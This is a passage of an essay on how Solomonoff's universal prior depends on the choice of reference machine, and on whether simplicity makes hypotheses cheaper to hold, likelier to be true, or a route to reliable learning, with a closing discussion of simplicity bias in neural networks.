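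For U and U′ this can happen quickly. The prior for U′ assigns half its probability to s and distributes the other half as the prior for U does. If the first ten bits match s, a learner using U′ gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the rest will match. But if the data come from a fair coin, on average the first mismatch comes at the second flip, and from then on the two priors give identical predictions.

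Other machines delay learning much longer. Suppose U″ copies out the rest of its input if the first bit is 0, and runs U on p only if the input is 1,000 ones followed by p. A learner who uses U″ and sees only zeros will give the next bit nearly even odds until about the 1,000th zero, because until then coin flips are a more probable explanation than any rule. More generally, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that Solomonoff's priors can take any values on sequences of a length fixed in advance.

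*Solomonoff induction* notes that the complexities per symbol given by two fixed machines converge as a sequence grows, but that for a fixed sequence, two machines can be chosen to make the complexities differ by any amount. Psychologists are in the second situation, since they work with melodies and small sets of amoebas. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend Solomonoff's approach but concede that it may be optimal only asymptotically. They recommend adding prior knowledge for short sequences.

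Neth argues that real learners can't rely on convergence even in the long run. Solomonoff's priors are uncomputable, so a real learner has to use a computable approximation. But Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. At each step, the program computes the predictor's probability for each possible next bit and outputs the less probable one. The predictor therefore never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, and it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero.

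If two approximations rule out different sequences in this way, the convergence theorem no longer applies. For example, suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip and another assigns probability 1 to every bit being 0. If only zeros appear, their predictions never converge. Neither is a serious approximation to Solomonoff's prior, but Neth's argument shows that serious approximations are not guaranteed to agree either. One could admit only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but this amounts to assuming that the computable sequences they rule out will never occur.

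A learner with a short list of candidate languages loses little by averaging their predictors instead of choosing one. A theorem in *Solomonoff induction* shows that averaging k predictors with equal weights gives a code at most log₂ k bits longer than the best predictor's, on any data. Averaging over 1,000 languages therefore adds at most 10 bits. Putnam's argument shows that no computable average can give this guarantee for all computable predictors at once.

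### Small and natural machines

U′ seems contrived because a description of it has to include all 1,000 bits of s. Requiring the reference machine to be small doesn't solve the problem, because the machine's size also depends on the language used to describe it. In descriptions written for U′, s takes one bit, so U′ itself has a short description. According to Neth, Rathmanner and Hutter explored whether some machines are more natural than others and reached no conclusion. *Solomonoff induction* suggests that any argument for a particular machine will probably be an argument for a particular inductive bias, a preference for some hypotheses before seeing data.

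Counting physical parts would at least exclude U′, which needs memory cells to store s. It would also limit how much the remaining machines disagree. If translators between two machines take 200 bits in each direction, the machines agree on the order of any two strings whose complexities differ by more than 400 bits. The order of short melodies could still depend on the machine. Even adding only "or else" to the language of Boolean formulas reversed the order of two concept types.

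### A language fixed by what the learner knows

Ebtekar and colleagues let the language depend on the learner's information instead of searching for a neutral machine. They give the machine U access to a store of data q, which contains everything the learner can consult, and call the combination an information vantage point. An object's complexity is then the length of the shortest pointer to it. For someone without the text of *Hamlet*, the pointer has to contain the whole play, perhaps compressed. For someone with an internet connection it can be a single command, and for someone who has memorised the play it can be just the title. A library of all possible books would not help, because directions to a particular book would be as long as the book.

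Let M be Solomonoff's predictor with access to q, and let P be any rival predictor whose code is the string p. Their theorem is that, on any data x,

(bits M uses for x) − (bits P uses for x) ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant.

Here I(p : x | q) is the number of bits that someone who already has q would save in describing x if they also had p. A rival can therefore do much better than M only if its code already contains information about the data, and the learner lacks that information.

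This handles U′ well. If s is one of a million files on the learner's disk, about 20 bits and a short command can specify it, so s should count as simple. If the learner has no access to s, a predictor with s built in can save about 1,000 bits when s occurs, but the learner could only have built that predictor by guessing 1,000 coin flips.

The reply still leaves some dependence on the machine, because the constant depends on U. With U″ as the reference machine, the constant would be about 1,000 bits, even if q contained a manual for every better computer. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can choose U so that the constants are small, but this again relies on a judgement about which machines are reasonable. The theorem guarantees only that no predictor the learner could realistically have built would have done much better than M, so M may still predict badly. The reply justifies a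 learner's use of its own language, but it doesn't make simplicity a property of the object, because two learners with different information get different description lengths for the same object.

### A language inferred from behaviour

Psychologists can accept that simplicity depends on the language, because they want to know what is simple for people. The relevant language is the one people's minds use, and researchers can try to infer it from what people learn, remember and choose.

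Description lengths fitted to people's choices add no information beyond those choices unless they also predict responses to new stimuli. Zhou and colleagues' melody model partly meets this standard because it helped predict what people improvised, but the researchers chose its operations rather than inferring them from behaviour.

We also can't separate the lengths of descriptions from the strength of people's preference for short ones by observing their choices. Suppose people choose a hypothesis of length L with probability proportional to 2^(−βL), where β is the strength of the preference. Doubling every length and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged. We can infer from the choices that one description is twice as long as another, but not how many bits either takes.

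Even a well-supported theory of the mental language would establish only which hypotheses people find simple, not whether they should trust those hypotheses. Discussions of Occam's razor often fail to distinguish three claims about simple hypotheses: that they take fewer resources to represent, that they are more likely to be true, and that preferring them leads to reliable learning.

### Cheaper to hold

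A hypothesis takes up less memory when its description is short in the language the learner uses to store it. This is true almost by definition and requires no assumption about the world. A learner with limited memory therefore has a reason to prefer short descriptions, but only in its storage language.

A hypothesis that is cheap to hold may still be expensive to find. Keinath-Esmail and Louis give an example from the theory of Boolean functions. The rule

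(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)

mentions six features. An equivalent rule joins eight clauses by "and", each of the form "a or c or e", and mentions 24. Yet finding a rule of the short kind that fits a set of examples is as hard, in general, as colouring a graph with three colours, a problem for which nobody expects a fast method. Finding one of the long kind is easy. One starts with every possible clause of up to three features and deletes those that some positive example violates. A learner with plenty of memory and little time should therefore use the language with the longer descriptions.

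### More likely to be true

*Simple Models in Complex Worlds* (Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, 2022) discusses the old idea that "simplicity is a sign of truth". A very weak version must be true. Fewer than 1,000 mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a probability above 1/1,000, so every hypothesis whose shortest program exceeds some length must have a probability of 1/1,000 or less. This holds in any language and for any prior. But that length might be a million bits, and the argument gives no reason to favour either of two particular hypotheses.

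A complex family of hypotheses can be more probable than a simpler family it contains. Every straight line is a cubic with some coefficients set to zero, so "the truth is a cubic or something simpler" can't be less probable than "the truth is a line". A preference for simplicity therefore has to apply to hypotheses that exclude one another.

No-free-lunch theorems show that data alone can't supply such a preference. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown function f that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). There are 19^16 functions that fit, or about 288 quintillion, and 19^15 of them give each possible value of f(0). If all functions are equally probable in advance, every answer still has probability 1/19.

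Most people would guess f(x) = x and predict 0. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits the three observations, and it predicts 9. The first guess can't be defended on the grounds that it belongs to a smaller family, since there are 361 functions of the form ax + b and also 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The second family looks contrived because someone constructed it after seeing the data, but a learner who had started with it would have no reason to abandon it after the three observations.

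Appealing to past success raises the same problem, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each with a randomly chosen function built in. A creature survives a day only if its function gives the right answer for that day's number. Those that survive the numbers 4, 8 and 11 have been right three times, but only one in 19 will survive a new number on the fourth day. Natural selection improves the survivors' chances on new numbers only if the initial population already favoured some functions.

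A common response is that real data are nothing like a random draw from all possible functions. Ebtekar and colleagues attribute to Goldblum and others the argument that learning machines succeed because real data sets have low complexity and the machines are biased toward low complexity. The premise that real data have low complexity is well supported, since common compressors shorten ordinary text far more than they could shorten almost any randomly chosen file.

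The compressibility of past data refutes the assumption that all data sets are equally probable, but expecting future data to be compressible too requires a further assumption. Among the functions that fit all the data so far, those that are patternless from then on vastly outnumber the rest. Past compression also gives no reason to prefer green to grue, since both hypotheses compress the emeralds observed so far equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore ask what the data have low complexity relative to, and why. Compressibility gives anyone who already trusts some inferences from past to future a good reason to expect the kinds of regularity that existing compressors detect, but it can't justify that trust on its own. Keinath-Esmail and Louis consider the key question for AI to be "why is the data that we care about so simple?"

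### Reliable learning

Trusting a short rule that fits the data requires a weaker assumption. Suppose a learner considers a fixed list of rules and sees m independent examples with correct labels. A rule that is wrong in at least 10% of cases fits all m with a probability of at most 0.9^m. Fewer than 2^20 rules have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so the chance that any of them that is wrong this often fits 176 examples is below 2^20 × 0.9^176, which is less than 1%. If the learner finds a rule shorter than 20 bits that fits every example, it can be fairly confident that the rule is wrong in fewer than 10% of cases. Computer scientists have cited theorems of this kind in support of Occam's razor.

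The proof uses the shortness of the descriptions only to limit how many rules there are. Herrmann proves a very similar theorem for a learner that considers the most complex hypotheses, and argues that the usual reading would then justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor". The online note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes the same point with rules whose serial numbers are prime. It describes most of them as very long programs, but the argument needs only serial numbers up to the number of examples, and these are short: a number up to a million takes 20 bits. A better illustration is a list of a million programs drawn at random from all 1,000-bit programs, for which the same 176 examples are enough.

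Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that a list is useful only if it contains a good rule, and a random list of long programs almost certainly won't. A learner who knows nothing about the target can start with the shortest descriptions and allow longer ones until something fits, but it can't start with the longest, because any description can be made longer. They still agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more credible. In their view, description length is a convenient way to order hypotheses, and another quantity with a lowest value could serve as well.

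The order still affects how much data the learner needs. If another language gives the true rule a description of just under 1,000 bits, the same guarantee takes 6,623 examples instead of 176. Any language that can express the rule will work with enough data, but in this example a language that suits the problem reduces the amount needed by a factor of nearly 40.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, use the difference between a simple rule and a small family of rules to criticise explanations of neural networks. The standard theorems of learning theory concern a family's capacity, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels, which need not match the length of the family's description. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter but infinite capacity, because a suitable α can fit any labels on suitably placed points.

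Large networks can fit even random labels, so recent explanations of their success appeal to a preference for simple individual functions rather than to a small family of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of individual functions to good prediction as the standard theorems do for families. They conclude that describing this preference as "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the problem look like a familiar principle of method.

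This is slightly too strong, because the counting argument can be extended to individual rules. If a network that fits the data has a short description in a language fixed beforehand, it probably predicts well, provided that old and new cases come independently from the same source. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss bounds of this type and reply that they are tight only when the functions that fit are compressible. That is correct, and it has to be assumed that a short description will fit the data, because nothing in the mathematics guarantees it.

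One defence they consider is that the world is simple, but this is a strong metaphysical claim, and anyone who infers it from the success of machine learning can't then use it to explain that success. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. This is more plausible for curated sets of photographs than for text copied wholesale from the internet.

The most modest defence limits the assumption to particular domains, where researchers can test it. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Batterman and Woodward, who attribute success on photographs to specific statistical regularities in natural images, which may not amount to simplicity. They also cite Teney and others, who report that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables.
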